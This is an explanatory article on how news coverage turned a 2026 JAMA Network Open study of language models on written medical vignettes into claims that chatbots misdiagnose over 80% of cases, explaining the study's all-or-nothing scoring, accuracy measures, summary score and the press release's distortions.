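# How the news reported the April 2026 JAMA Network Open study of chatbot diagnosis

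## Background: diagnosis, the institutions and the news before April 2026

On 13 April 2026, researchers led by a team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, published a study of chatbot diagnosis in JAMA Network Open that tested artificial intelligence on written medical cases. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 29 cases to 21 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On questions about which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms, the share of a model's answers that were not fully correct often exceeded 80%. The Financial Times reported the same day that chatbots misdiagnose in over 80% of early cases. As the story was retold, a score on written cases became a claim about misdiagnosed patients, although the study had no patients. One example is the OECD's *AI Chatbots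 Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), a machine-written database entry on the website of an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to its summary, chatbots gave "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases".

### Differential diagnosis, final diagnosis and misdiagnosis

Doctors seldom know at once what is wrong with a new patient, so they draw up a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, called a differential diagnosis. The Washington Post illustrated the kind of case in the study with a 30-year-old woman who has abdominal pain, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). Her pain could come from appendicitis, a kidney stone, gallstones, a twisted ovary or an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb.

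The list guides what the doctor does next. If it includes ectopic pregnancy, the doctor orders a pregnancy test, and if it includes a twisted ovary, an ultrasound. Each result rules out a condition or makes it more likely. If the pregnancy test is negative and a scan shows a swollen appendix, the doctor diagnoses appendicitis. This is the final diagnosis, the single condition a doctor names once the findings are in. A final diagnosis is usually easier to mark than a list, because there is one right answer and most of the evidence points to it.

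An incomplete list of possible diagnoses differs from a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor forgot kidney stones, an examiner could fairly mark the list down, but the woman has appendicitis, which was on the list and which the scan found, so nobody told her anything false. Leaving out appendicitis would be more dangerous, because a doctor who has not thought of it may not order the scan and may send her home with the wrong explanation. Whether an omission leads to a wrong diagnosis depends on which condition is missing and what later tests find. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, called differential diagnoses "central to clinical reasoning" in a press release from the hospital system Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Poor performance on them is a weakness even when the final diagnosis is right.

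Misdiagnosis means giving a patient a wrong diagnosis. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient with abdominal pain that it is a stomach ulcer when it is pancreatic cancer. Patient safety specialists more often use the broader term diagnostic error. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) treats a 2015 National Academy definition of that term as authoritative. Under it, a diagnostic error is a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient, so a correct diagnosis that arrives too late also counts. Both terms apply only when a patient has an actual illness.

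A vignette is a written patient case for teaching or testing, with an answer key that its writers settled in advance. Rao and colleagues used 29 vignettes from an online medical manual, and the hospital system's review board exempted the work as research without human participants. A model that did badly on a vignette lost marks on a test, but nobody received a diagnosis from it, so the study could not measure how often chatbots misdiagnose people.

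### The journal, the press release and the embargo

JAMA Network Open belongs to the American Medical Association, which launched it as the thirteenth journal in its JAMA Network. It is separate from JAMA, the association's best-known journal, though the two names are easily confused. Wolters Kluwer's catalogue lists it as an international, peer-reviewed general medical journal, meaning that other experts assess papers before the editors accept them. It is also open access, so anyone who saw an 80% figure in a headline in April 2026 could read the study for free and check what the figure referred to.

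Reporters often first learn of a study from a press release, a short, plain-language account that a journal or the researchers' institution sends to the news media. The Council of Science Editors' *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media* recommends that a journal's press materials describe a study's limitations as well as its results, and disclose any conflicts of interest. When the researchers' institution writes the release, the council advises it to coordinate the timing with the journal. The council also acknowledges that news coverage builds journals' brands and brings them readers and citations.

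Many releases go out under embargo. Reporters get the paper early and agree to hold their stories until a set date and time, which for medical research is usually the moment of publication. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, this gives them time to report properly and seek outside comment, and it reduces mistakes from racing to be first. The Council of Science Editors considers three to five days reasonable. Embargoes let a newspaper print a finished story, with quotations, on the day a paper comes out. They also mean that the first stories reach the public before most scientists can read the paper and object.

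### Mass General Brigham, MESH and Harvard Medical School

The way medicine is organised in Boston helps explain why news reports credited the study to different institutions. Mass General Brigham is a nonprofit hospital system founded by Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Its *Members and Affiliates* page also lists three specialty hospitals and seven community hospitals. Some of the system's hospitals teach Harvard's medical students.

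Unlike most American medical schools, Harvard Medical School neither owns nor operates any hospital. It has agreements with 15 independent hospitals and research institutes, according to its *Affiliated Hospitals and Research Institutes*. Those institutions govern themselves and employ the more than 12,000 physicians and scientists who hold Harvard appointments. A hospital employee can therefore also be a Harvard professor. Succi, for example, is an emergency radiologist at Massachusetts General and an associate professor at Harvard Medical School, according to his Mass General Brigham staff profile, *Marc Succi, MD*. The lead author, Arya Rao, is a Harvard student working towards a medical degree and a doctorate.

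Succi founded the group behind the study, the MESH (Medically Engineered Solutions in Healthcare) Incubator, in 2016 and directs it. Mass General Brigham's *Everything You Need to Know About MESH Core 2024*, an account of one of the incubator's courses, and its *MESH Core 2025* both place the group at Mass General Brigham and Harvard Medical School.

In the paper, Rao and colleagues list Harvard Medical School first among their affiliations and the MESH Incubator second, under Mass General Brigham. Harvard College and medical schools in Missouri and Massachusetts appear further down. According to the press release, Mass General Brigham researchers from MESH led the work. "Mass General Brigham" is therefore the most accurate short credit. "Harvard" has some basis, but it leaves out the hospital system whose researchers led the study.

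### Health chatbots in the news, January to April 2026

By the time the study was published, AI companies had begun to market products directly to patients. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask about them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. The company suggested using the service to understand test results or prepare for an appointment, and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At first only a small group of early users had access, and others could join a waiting list. On 23 July, more than three months after the study came out, OpenAI announced a launch to US users aged 18 and over.

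Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, followed with Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. In the Fortune report *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, Kahn (2026) linked the timing to a large healthcare investment conference in San Francisco that week and to the company's rivalry with OpenAI. Much of the product was for hospitals and insurers, with tools for tasks such as checking whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. Anthropic also let paying subscribers in the United States connect their health records and lab results so that Claude could summarise their medical history or explain a test. The company said it had designed Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to health professionals.

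Rao and colleagues cited both announcements when they cautioned against vendors' claims that general-purpose models are ready for clinical use with patients. They read OpenAI's page somewhat harshly, given its disclaimer about diagnosis, though a service that interprets people's lab results does encourage people to ask medical questions. The researchers tested neither product. They ran their analyses between January and December 2025, before either launch, using general models without access to anyone's records.

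The number of people who ask chatbots about their health was also news that April. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, reported a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations concerned with ageing and the cost of care. More than 5,500 US adults answered between 27 October and 22 December 2025, and 25% had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. West Health (2026) calculated that this was over 66 million Americans. It released the findings on 15 April, two days after the study was published, so the first day's stories could not have included that number. Later stories reported both. Tangermann, in *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, combined them to portray a public that takes flawed advice from chatbots instead of seeing a doctor.

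The survey gives only limited support to that picture. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, Raynes and Maese found that 59% used it to read up before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. The questions were often mild: 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise and 58% about physical symptoms, while 38% had researched a diagnosis or condition. The survey also counted AI features built into web searches, such as Google's summaries, which 55% had used. Only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of what they got.

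Fourteen percent of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a doctor's visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese projected this to 14 million adults. Tangermann reported "over nine million", which is roughly 14% of 66 million; Gallup's larger estimate does not follow from that calculation. The survey did not establish how many of the people who skipped a visit had needed one, or how many had received wrong advice.

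Other polls suggest that the one-in-four figure is about right. PBS News (2026), in an Associated Press story, reported that at least three recent surveys had similar results. In one of them, described by the polling firm SSRS, the health policy organisation KFF questioned 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% turned to AI for health information and advice. That figure included mental health, and 29% had used AI for physical health in the past year.

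Criticism of health chatbots had grown over the same months. On 21 January the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked their use in medicine as the most significant health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In February, Nature Medicine published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford experiment in which people using a chatbot judged invented medical scenarios no better than people using their usual methods. The Star in Malaysia ran a New York Times article on the experiment under the headline *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, which would also have suited much of the April coverage.

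By 11 March, the American broadcaster NPR was treating the subject as a trend. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) discussed the Oxford work alongside a study with an author at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, that tested how urgently chatbots tell people to seek care. The advice understated the seriousness of the condition in 52% of the emergency cases. One invented patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and was close to respiratory failure, but the chatbot did not direct the patient to an emergency department. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, said that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies correctly but made mistakes in more complicated cases, where the question was how long a patient could safely wait. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT.

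That 52% concerned the urgency of advice, whereas the April study's 80% concerned lists of possible conditions, so the two percentages cannot be compared. In a headline, either could easily be mistaken for the rate at which chatbots get medicine wrong. The doctors Riddle interviewed were less negative than the headline. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, encouraged patients to use the tools because, he said, the advice is much better than nothing for people who cannot easily see a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, advised against relying on them in an emergency but recommended them just before or after an appointment, which is when most of the recent users in the Gallup survey said they used them.

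## What the study tested and what its 80% figure means

Many of the best-known tests of medical chatbots have used multiple-choice licensing exams, which are easy to mark but consist of separate questions. A doctor with a real patient has to revise an opinion as each result arrives. To test the models in a way closer to this, Rao and colleagues used cases that unfold in steps and marked the answers at every step. The figure of over 80% is for the differential diagnosis step only, and it uses the stricter of two ways of counting right answers.

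### The models, the cases and the markers

The 21 models came from five companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made six each, Anthropic made five, and the Chinese company DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI made two each. Some, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, dated from 2024, while others, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came out in the second half of 2025.

The cases came from the January 2025 update of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work from the drug company Merck that is called the Merck Manual in the United States and Canada. Independent experts write the interactive case studies in its professional edition, and other experts review them before publication. Their questions fall into five types: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing (which tests to order), final diagnosis, management (how to treat the patient) and miscellaneous medical knowledge related to the case.

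Each model went through all 29 cases three times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The total was 16,254 responses, or 258 questions per model in each run. That is about nine questions per case, most of them unrelated to the differential diagnosis. If each case has one differential question, a model's failure rate on that task is based on only 29 different questions, since repeating the cases shows how consistent a model is but adds no new ones. A failure rate above 80% would then mean that in a typical run the model got at least 24 of the 29 less than fully right.

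The researchers tested most models through a programming interface, sending the full conversation, including the model's own earlier answers, with every new question. For three OpenAI models, they typed the case step by step into the ordinary web version, using a single session so that the earlier steps remained available to the model. They turned off web search wherever they could. They also left off optional reasoning settings, which let a model work through a problem at length before answering, because they wanted to assess the base models.

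Nine medical students, all co-authors of the paper, marked the answers against the manual's answer keys, matching each model's free text to the manual's answer options. Only one student marked each response, and the main text doesn't report how often two students would have agreed. But different students usually marked the three runs, and each model's scores varied little between runs, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the results.

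### A case from the manual

The MSD Manual's *Leg Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* is an example of such a case, though it may not have been one of the 29. A man comes to an emergency department in December after two days of worsening pain in his lower right leg. A few hours earlier, he began to feel ill and thought he had a fever. He has not injured the leg, but it has often been slightly swollen by the end of the day since he had heart bypass surgery.

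The MSD Manual then adds his medical history and the results of a physical examination. Surgeons took a vein from his right leg for the bypass seven years ago. He has type 2 diabetes and has never had a blood clot. His temperature is 38.5°C and his pulse is 118 beats a minute. A warm, red, mildly tender patch measuring 15 by 10 centimetres covers part of his right calf, which is two centimetres wider than the left.

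The MSD Manual's differential question comes at this point, before any blood results or scans. The question is which of the listed conditions "cannot be excluded based on history and physical examination", and it allows more than one choice. A skin infection would explain the fever and the red patch, but a clot in a deep vein can also make a calf swollen, warm and red, and nobody has looked for one.

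The MSD Manual gives the test results only after this question and another about which tests to order. The white blood cell count is 14,500, which is high and fits an infection. The X-ray is normal, and so is the ultrasound of the leg veins, which makes a clot much less likely. The final question then asks for the most likely diagnosis and allows only one choice. It is easier because the model has far more information and has to get only one thing right.

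The model also receives the test results regardless of its earlier answers. A model that left a blood clot off its differential still gets the ultrasound result, while a doctor who made the same omission might never have ordered the ultrasound. A high score on final diagnosis therefore does not show that a chatbot would have reached the same answer if it had had to choose the tests, which is a good reason to examine the differential separately.

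The manual's differential questions vary a little. The Merck Manual's *Left-sided Abdominal Pain in a 45-yr-old Man* repeats the wording of the leg case. In *Exertional Dyspnea in a 76 YO Man*, a case of breathlessness, the question covers only "common and/or dangerous" conditions that the doctor cannot exclude. With either wording, the answer depends on how unlikely a condition has to be before a doctor rules it out, and two competent doctors could set different thresholds. The question can also come later in a case, as in the MSD Manual's *31-year-old woman with nausea and increased thirst*, which has a second differential step after the lab results and a first diagnosis.

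It is less clear whether the models saw the answer options. They probably did, because Rao and colleagues write that they presented the questions "exactly as presented in the MSD Manual", and a question that begins "which of the following" makes little sense without the list. But they do not say so directly in the main text, and they describe students matching free text to options, which would also fit a test in which the models had to think of the conditions themselves.

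What the 80% figure means depends on whether the models saw the options. If they did, they were choosing from a list, which is easier than "generating" a differential diagnosis, as the paper describes the task. If they didn't, a model could fail for leaving out a condition that a doctor might reasonably leave out too.

### Why a mostly correct answer counts as a failure

The paper defines the failure rate as the proportion of questions "not answered fully correctly". To pass, a model had to pick every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options, six of which are correct according to the manual. A model that picks five of the six and nothing else gets nine of the ten options right, but it fails. The failure rate counts this the same as picking all six plus an incorrect option, or picking only incorrect options.

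This rule produces high failure rates even when most individual judgements are right. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of judging each option correctly, and that its judgements are independent. Its chance of getting all ten options right is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so it would fail about 80% of the questions. The table gives the failure rate for other numbers of options, and for a model that judges 75% of options correctly.

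| Options in the question | Failure rate if each judgement is 85% likely to be right | Failure rate if each is 75% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 39% | 58% |
| 5 | 56% | 76% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |

These are illustrations, and real questions would give somewhat lower failure rates for the same accuracy because mistakes tend to cluster. A model that misreads a case will get several options wrong on that question, so more of the other questions will be fully correct than the calculation assumes.

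The models did much better on the paper's other measure, accuracy. Averaged over all the questions, it ranged from 0.81 for the weakest model to 0.90 for the strongest. Rao and colleagues define accuracy as the mean proportion correct across the three runs, which could in principle mean the proportion of runs in which the model got everything right. If so, accuracy and failure rate would add up to one, and a failure rate above 0.80 on the differential questions would mean an accuracy below 0.20.

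The paper's results rule this out. The researchers used a regression, a statistical analysis that estimates the effect of each factor separately, to compare the other question types with diagnostic testing. Accuracy was 0.08 lower on differential diagnosis and 0.13 higher on final diagnosis, a difference of about 0.21 between the two. If accuracy on the differential questions had been below 0.20, accuracy on final diagnosis, the best type, would have been at most about 0.41, and no model could have averaged 0.81 overall. The accuracy score must therefore include credit for partly correct answers, as the paper's reference to "full credit" also suggests.

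The same numbers give a rough estimate of accuracy on differential diagnosis. In the regression, accuracy is 0.05 higher on management and 0.08 higher on miscellaneous questions than on diagnostic testing. If the five question types count equally and the average model scores about 0.855 overall, the middle of the reported range, accuracy is about 0.82 on diagnostic testing, 0.95 on final diagnosis and 0.74 on differential diagnosis. An article on Peter Attia MD, an American physician's website about longevity, also puts differential accuracy at around 75%, and explains that the failure rate is much higher than this implies because it allows no partial credit. As the table shows, a model that is right about three-quarters of the options will fail roughly three times in four on questions with only about five options.

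An accuracy of 0.74 is less impressive than it sounds. If the markers gave credit for each option separately, as the team did in an earlier study, tossing a coin for every condition on the list would score about 0.50. On differential diagnosis, the models made most of the individual judgements correctly but seldom produced a list that matched the manual's exactly.

There is also some doubt about how many models failed more than 80% of the time. The paper's results section describes the failure rates on differential diagnosis as "often exceeding 0.80", which leaves room for exceptions. The medical news service HealthDay and 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises research for doctors, both reported that the rates exceeded 0.80 in all the models. The two descriptions are compatible if every model was above 0.80, but a reader could not tell that from the results section alone.

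### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM), to reward models for doing reasonably well at everything and penalise them for a serious weakness in one area. To calculate it, they marked a model's accuracy for each of the five types of question on a radar plot, a chart with one spoke per type running out from a centre. They then joined the points and divided the area inside by the area for a model with perfect accuracy.

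The lines from the centre divide the shape into five triangles. The area of each is half the product of two neighbouring accuracies, multiplied by the sine of 72 degrees, the angle between the spokes. The half and the sine appear in both areas and cancel out. With the question types in the paper's order, the formula is:

PrIME-LLM = (DD × DT + DT × FD + FD × M + M × Q + Q × DD) / 5

Here DD is accuracy on differential diagnosis, DT on diagnostic testing, FD on final diagnosis, M on management and Q on the miscellaneous questions.

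The formula gives a second way to check how the researchers counted accuracy. Grok 4, from xAI, had the highest score, 0.78. If its accuracy was 1 on everything except differential diagnosis (DD), the formula becomes (3 + 2 × DD) / 5, and DD has to be 0.45 to give 0.78. If Grok 4 was less accurate elsewhere, its DD accuracy must have been higher. With 0.95 on each of the other four types, it would need about 0.63, and with 0.90, about 0.82.

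If Grok 4 also failed more than 80% of the differential questions, it got fewer than 20% of them fully right, yet its accuracy on them was at least 45%. Only partial credit can explain the gap. A model with an accuracy of 0.20 on differential diagnosis could not score above 0.68 even if it made no other mistakes, but the eleven models that the paper classes as reasoning models averaged 0.76.

PrIME-LLM scores are lower than the accuracies behind them, mainly because the formula multiplies accuracies together. A model with the same accuracy on all five question types would score the square of that accuracy. Squaring the overall accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives about 0.66 and 0.81, close to the actual score range of 0.64 to 0.78. A score of 0.64 therefore does not mean that a model got 64% of the questions right, but Mass General Brigham's press release gave the scores as percentages, from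 64% to 78%, which makes them easy to misread that way.

Squaring also explains much of the advantage the researchers claim for the score, which is that it separates the models more clearly than accuracy does. The score does spread the models over a wider range, but it mostly stretches differences that accuracy already shows. The two measures put the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

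The PrIME-LLM score also does not penalise unevenness very heavily. Peter Attia MD explains that a model averaging 85% but getting only 50% in one area would have its score dragged down by the weak area. If the other four accuracies are equal, the formula gives this model 0.71, compared with 0.72 for a model with 85% in every area.

The order of the spokes can matter more. A model with zero accuracy on two types of question and perfect accuracy on the other three scores 0.40 if those two types are next to each other on the chart and 0.20 if they are not. There is no medical reason to prefer one order over another.

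### What the researchers found

The models were weakest at differential diagnosis and generally strongest at final diagnosis. This was true of old and new models from different companies. Accuracy was sometimes only modestly lower on differential diagnosis than in other areas. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the best performers, was only 0.05 less accurate on it than on diagnostic testing. Failure rates differed widely, with HealthDay reporting rates below 0.40 for final diagnosis, less than half those for differential diagnosis.

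Six models led the PrIME-LLM ranking: Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and both of Google's Gemini 3.0 models. Many of the differences among them were not statistically significant, so Grok 4's first place means little. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Rao and colleagues found no significant difference between the companies and advised against choosing a model by its maker.

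The eleven reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the summary score, against 0.67 for the other ten. The researchers describe the gain as modest, and on plain accuracy it was about 0.04 after they adjusted for the type of question. They also left optional reasoning settings off, so they tested any model with such a setting without a feature designed for hard problems. The comparison may therefore understate what reasoning can add.

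Eighteen of the models could interpret images such as X-rays, scans and heart tracings. Seven of them did significantly better on questions with images than on those without, and the rest showed no significant difference. The patient's sex made no consistent difference. Failure rates were highest in cases about young and middle-aged adults, but age did not predict accuracy in the regression. The study had only 29 cases, so one or two hard ones in an age group could account for the pattern. Some cases were difficult for models from every company.

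The paper is inconsistent on a few details. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the lowest PrIME-LLM scores in one paragraph, but Gemini 1.5 Flash has the lowest in the summary at the top, and a later paragraph uses that model's 0.64 as the example of a weak score. Mass General Brigham also put Gemini 1.5 Flash last. A journalist could therefore have found support in the paper for calling either model the worst. In the results on images, GPT-4.5 has an advantage of 0.10, or ten percentage points, which is described in the same sentence as nearly five points. None of this changes the finding on differential diagnosis.

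### The study's limits and the researchers' warning

Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with doctors. No doctor took the test, so doctors' failure rate is unknown and could be high. Under all-or-nothing marking, a doctor who agreed with the manual on 85% of the options in ten-option questions would also fail most of the questions. The 80% failure rate therefore cannot show that chatbots are worse than doctors at this task.

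The cases are also freely available online, and the researchers could not rule out that some models had been trained on them. If so, the scores are probably too high, because a model might have reproduced an answer from its training data instead of working it out. This possibility makes the good results on final diagnosis less reliable, but it does not explain the poor results on differential diagnosis, which training on the cases should have improved.

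The lack of tools probably lowered the scores. The models could not consult medical guidelines, use a clinical calculator or look anything up. The researchers accept that such tools might improve performance, and they describe their results as a baseline rather than the best the systems can do. People who ask chatbots health questions often have web search switched on, so the test conditions differ from ordinary use as well as from a hospital.

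Despite these limits, the researchers conclude that current models "still lack the reasoning processes needed for safe clinical use". In their view, doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down as evidence arrives, while language models settle too early on a single answer. A model can therefore score well on tests that reward only the final diagnosis and still be unreliable when a patient's problem is least clear. They fear that companies will use good final-diagnosis scores to sell chatbots as diagnostic tools. For now, they would limit the models to well-defined tasks with little uncertainty, under a clinician's supervision.

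The practical part of this argument is sound. Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot at home is at the early stage where the models did worst, and usually hasn't had a physical examination. A strict standard is also partly justified, because the one condition missing from a list may be the dangerous one. But the failure rate can't show how often that happened, because leaving out a blood clot and leaving out a trivial muscle strain count equally as failures.

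The claim that models settle too early has weaker support. The results show that the models' lists seldom matched the manual's, but they do not establish why. A list failed if it left out correct options, as a model that settled on one condition would do, or if it included conditions that the manual rules out, as an overly cautious model would do. The main text does not report how many failures were of each kind. The gap between differential and final diagnosis does not show that models settle too early either, because the final question comes with more information and has only one right answer.

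### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Some of the same researchers had run a similar test three years earlier. Rao, Pang and colleagues gave the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023 all 36 case studies then in the MSD Manual, and reported the results in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023). They copied the cases into the chatbot in order, left out the questions that required images and ran each case three times. The 2026 paper presents its method as a development of this one.

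Rao and colleagues explain their marking more fully in the earlier paper. They gave ChatGPT a point for each correct decision. If a question listed several tests and asked which were appropriate, the chatbot earned a point for each test it accepted or rejected in agreement with the manual. Its accuracy was the number of points divided by the number of decisions. Two people independently marked every answer by entering it into the manual's web pages, and they never disagreed.

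On this measure ChatGPT scored about 72% overall, with 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. Its best score was 83.8%, on a case of testicular cancer in a 28-year-old man, and its worst was 55.9%, on the case of a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches were caused by a phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. The researchers suggested that it might do better on more common conditions. In some of its errors on diagnosis questions, it refused to give any diagnosis, which is hard to describe as settling too early on one answer.

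In 2023 the team reported no failure rate and concluded that ChatGPT "achieves impressive accuracy in clinical decision-making". The newer models did better, with overall accuracy between 81% and 90%. Their accuracy on differential diagnosis was roughly 74%, by the estimate above, compared with 60.3% in 2023. The comparison is inexact because the 2026 study used fewer cases and may have given partial credit differently. Still, someone who compared the 60% accuracy from 2023 with the 80% failure rate from 2026 would conclude that chatbots had become much worse at differential diagnosis, when they had very probably improved.

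Both studies found that chatbots were relatively weak at differential diagnosis. In 2023 Rao and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's accuracy was 15.8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on miscellaneous knowledge questions. The regression in the 2026 paper gives a difference of about 16 points. The models had improved on both kinds of question, but the gap had hardly changed. That is better evidence for the researchers' concern than the 80% figure in the headlines.

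## 13 April 2026: the press release and the Financial Times report

Most reporters would have learned of the study from Mass General Brigham's press release. Its headline was restrained, with no percentage and only the claim that AI "remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities". The word "misdiagnose" appears in neither the release nor the paper's main text. But the hospital system changed some of the results when it simplified them, and one change made the chatbots look better than they were.

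### An "appropriate" differential diagnosis

Mass General Brigham wrote that all the models "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time", the result that made the news. Other summaries of the paper also report a failure rate above 80% for all the models, but "appropriate" is the hospital system's own word. Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so a list with a single omission failed. Mass General Brigham did not explain this in the release. It mentioned that medical students assessed the models, but not that they marked against an answer key.

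Doctors use "appropriate" more loosely than that. If a chatbot suggested a skin infection and a blood clot for the man with a fever and a swollen leg, but left out a third condition in the manual's answer, a doctor might still call the list appropriate because it would lead to the right tests. Someone who read only the release would think that more than four in five lists were unfit for use, which the failure rate does not show.

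Mass General Brigham also left out the accuracy scores, which ran from 81% to 90% overall and would have shown reporters that the models got most individual judgements right. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models did poorly on differential diagnosis "relative to other reasoning stages", but Mass General Brigham dropped that qualification and wrote only that the models "performed poorly" at the earlier steps.

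The release was clearer on other points. It defined a differential diagnosis as a list of potential diagnoses that doctors can test, and said that the researchers gave the models more information and moved them to the next stage even if they had failed at the list. A careful reader could infer that a model might fail at the list and still name the right disease.

Iraola Iribarren (2026), reporting for the broadcaster Euronews on 14 April, kept the distinction only in the body of the article, which used the release's phrase about differential diagnosis. In the summary above it, the models "fail to produce an appropriate early diagnosis". "Early diagnosis" is easier to understand than "differential diagnosis", but it makes a faulty list of possibilities sound like a faulty answer.

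Another sentence in the release was accurate but easy to misread. Mass General Brigham said the researchers gave the models information gradually, beginning with "basics like a patient's age, gender and symptoms" and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. The release does not specify when in this sequence the differential question came. Kumar (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots misdiagnose in over 80% of early medical cases*, an item for the Indian news-summary app Inshorts, that the models failed when they had only the basics. In the manual's leg case, the question comes after the full medical history and the physical examination. If the other cases follow the same pattern, the models had considerably more information than Kumar's readers would have thought, which makes their mistakes somewhat harder to excuse.

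### The figure for final diagnosis

According to the release, every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. That is hard to reconcile with HealthDay's report that failure rates for final diagnosis were less than 0.40. If every model had been right more than 90% of the time, every failure rate would have been below 0.10, and there would have been no reason to report 0.40 as the upper limit.

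Other coverage suggests that the 90% figure belongs to the best models. The technology publication The Register put the "leading models" at 91%, according to an excerpt in *LLMs fail in 8 out of 10 early differential diagnosis cases*, a discussion site post by supersquirrel (2026). At the other end, a model with a failure rate just under 40% would have got about 11 of the 29 final diagnoses wrong, if each case had one such question.

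The hospital system probably took its two headline numbers from two different measures. Peter Attia MD reports both: accuracy of about 85% to 95% on final diagnosis and management, and failure rates of up to 40% on final diagnosis. These seem incompatible at first because a final diagnosis question usually has one right answer, so it is not obvious how a model could be partly correct.

The team's 2023 study suggests how. It gave a point for each option correctly accepted or rejected. If a question offers five diagnoses and the model picks a wrong one, it has accepted a wrong diagnosis and rejected the right one, but it has also correctly rejected the other three, so it scores 60%. With ten options, it would score 80%.

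If the researchers marked the 2026 answers in the same way, a model that named the wrong disease in 40% of cases would have this accuracy:

- with five options, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84
- with ten options, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92

Because accuracy gives partial credit, a model could name the wrong disease four times in ten and still have an accuracy above 90%. It would be wrong to say that such a model reached a correct diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The failure rate counts how often the model named the wrong condition, so it is the more natural measure when a question has one right answer, while partial credit is more informative for a list. The release seems to have done the reverse, using the failure rate for the list and accuracy for the single answer.

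This widened the contrast between the two tasks, as the table shows.

| How the answers are counted | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Share fully correct | Under 20% | Over 60% |
| Accuracy, with partial credit | About 75% | About 85% to 95% |
| Figures in the press release | Under 20% | Over 90% |

The models did better at final diagnosis on both measures, as the release indicated. But the gap in the release was more than 70 percentage points, compared with 10 to 20 points with partial credit and over 40 without it. Only the best models could have had a gap of more than 70 points on a single measure.

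The release overstated the success of the weaker chatbots. The study's researchers feared that companies would use good final-diagnosis scores as marketing, and a company could now cite a hospital system for the claim that every model tested was right more than nine times in ten.

### Laboratory results, images and doctors

The release also claimed that most of the models became more accurate when they received laboratory results and imaging "in addition to text". Rao and colleagues found only that seven (39%) of the 18 models that could interpret images did significantly better on questions with images, by 6 to 10 percentage points. In the discussion, they call the gains "limited and inconsistent".

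Even the count of seven may be too high. Researchers who make 18 comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can expect about one significant result by chance. The paper describes no correction for this in the image comparisons. Under the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, only GPT-4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 would still show a significant gain.

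The comparison also cannot show that images helped, because the questions with images were different from those without, and may have been easier. The paper does not compare answers with and without laboratory results, which were already part of the written cases.

The word "most" may not have originated with the hospital system. HealthDay, whose article closely follows the paper's reported findings, also wrote that image inputs improved accuracy in most models, and described "robust multimodal performance", meaning performance with images as well as text. Both may have drawn on a summary from the researchers that counted every model that scored higher on image questions, whether or not the difference was significant. If so, the inconsistency began with the researchers, and a press officer who trusted their summary would have repeated it in good faith.

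Another problem is that the quotations in the release invite a comparison with doctors. Marc Succi, the corresponding author, told Mass General Brigham that differential diagnoses underlie an "art of medicine" that AI "cannot currently replicate". Arya Rao, the lead author, said the team had gone beyond treating the models like test-takers and had put them "in the position of a doctor". But the study was still a test of the models, and it did not give the same test to doctors. The release omits the researchers' caveat that they did not design the study for comparisons with doctors.

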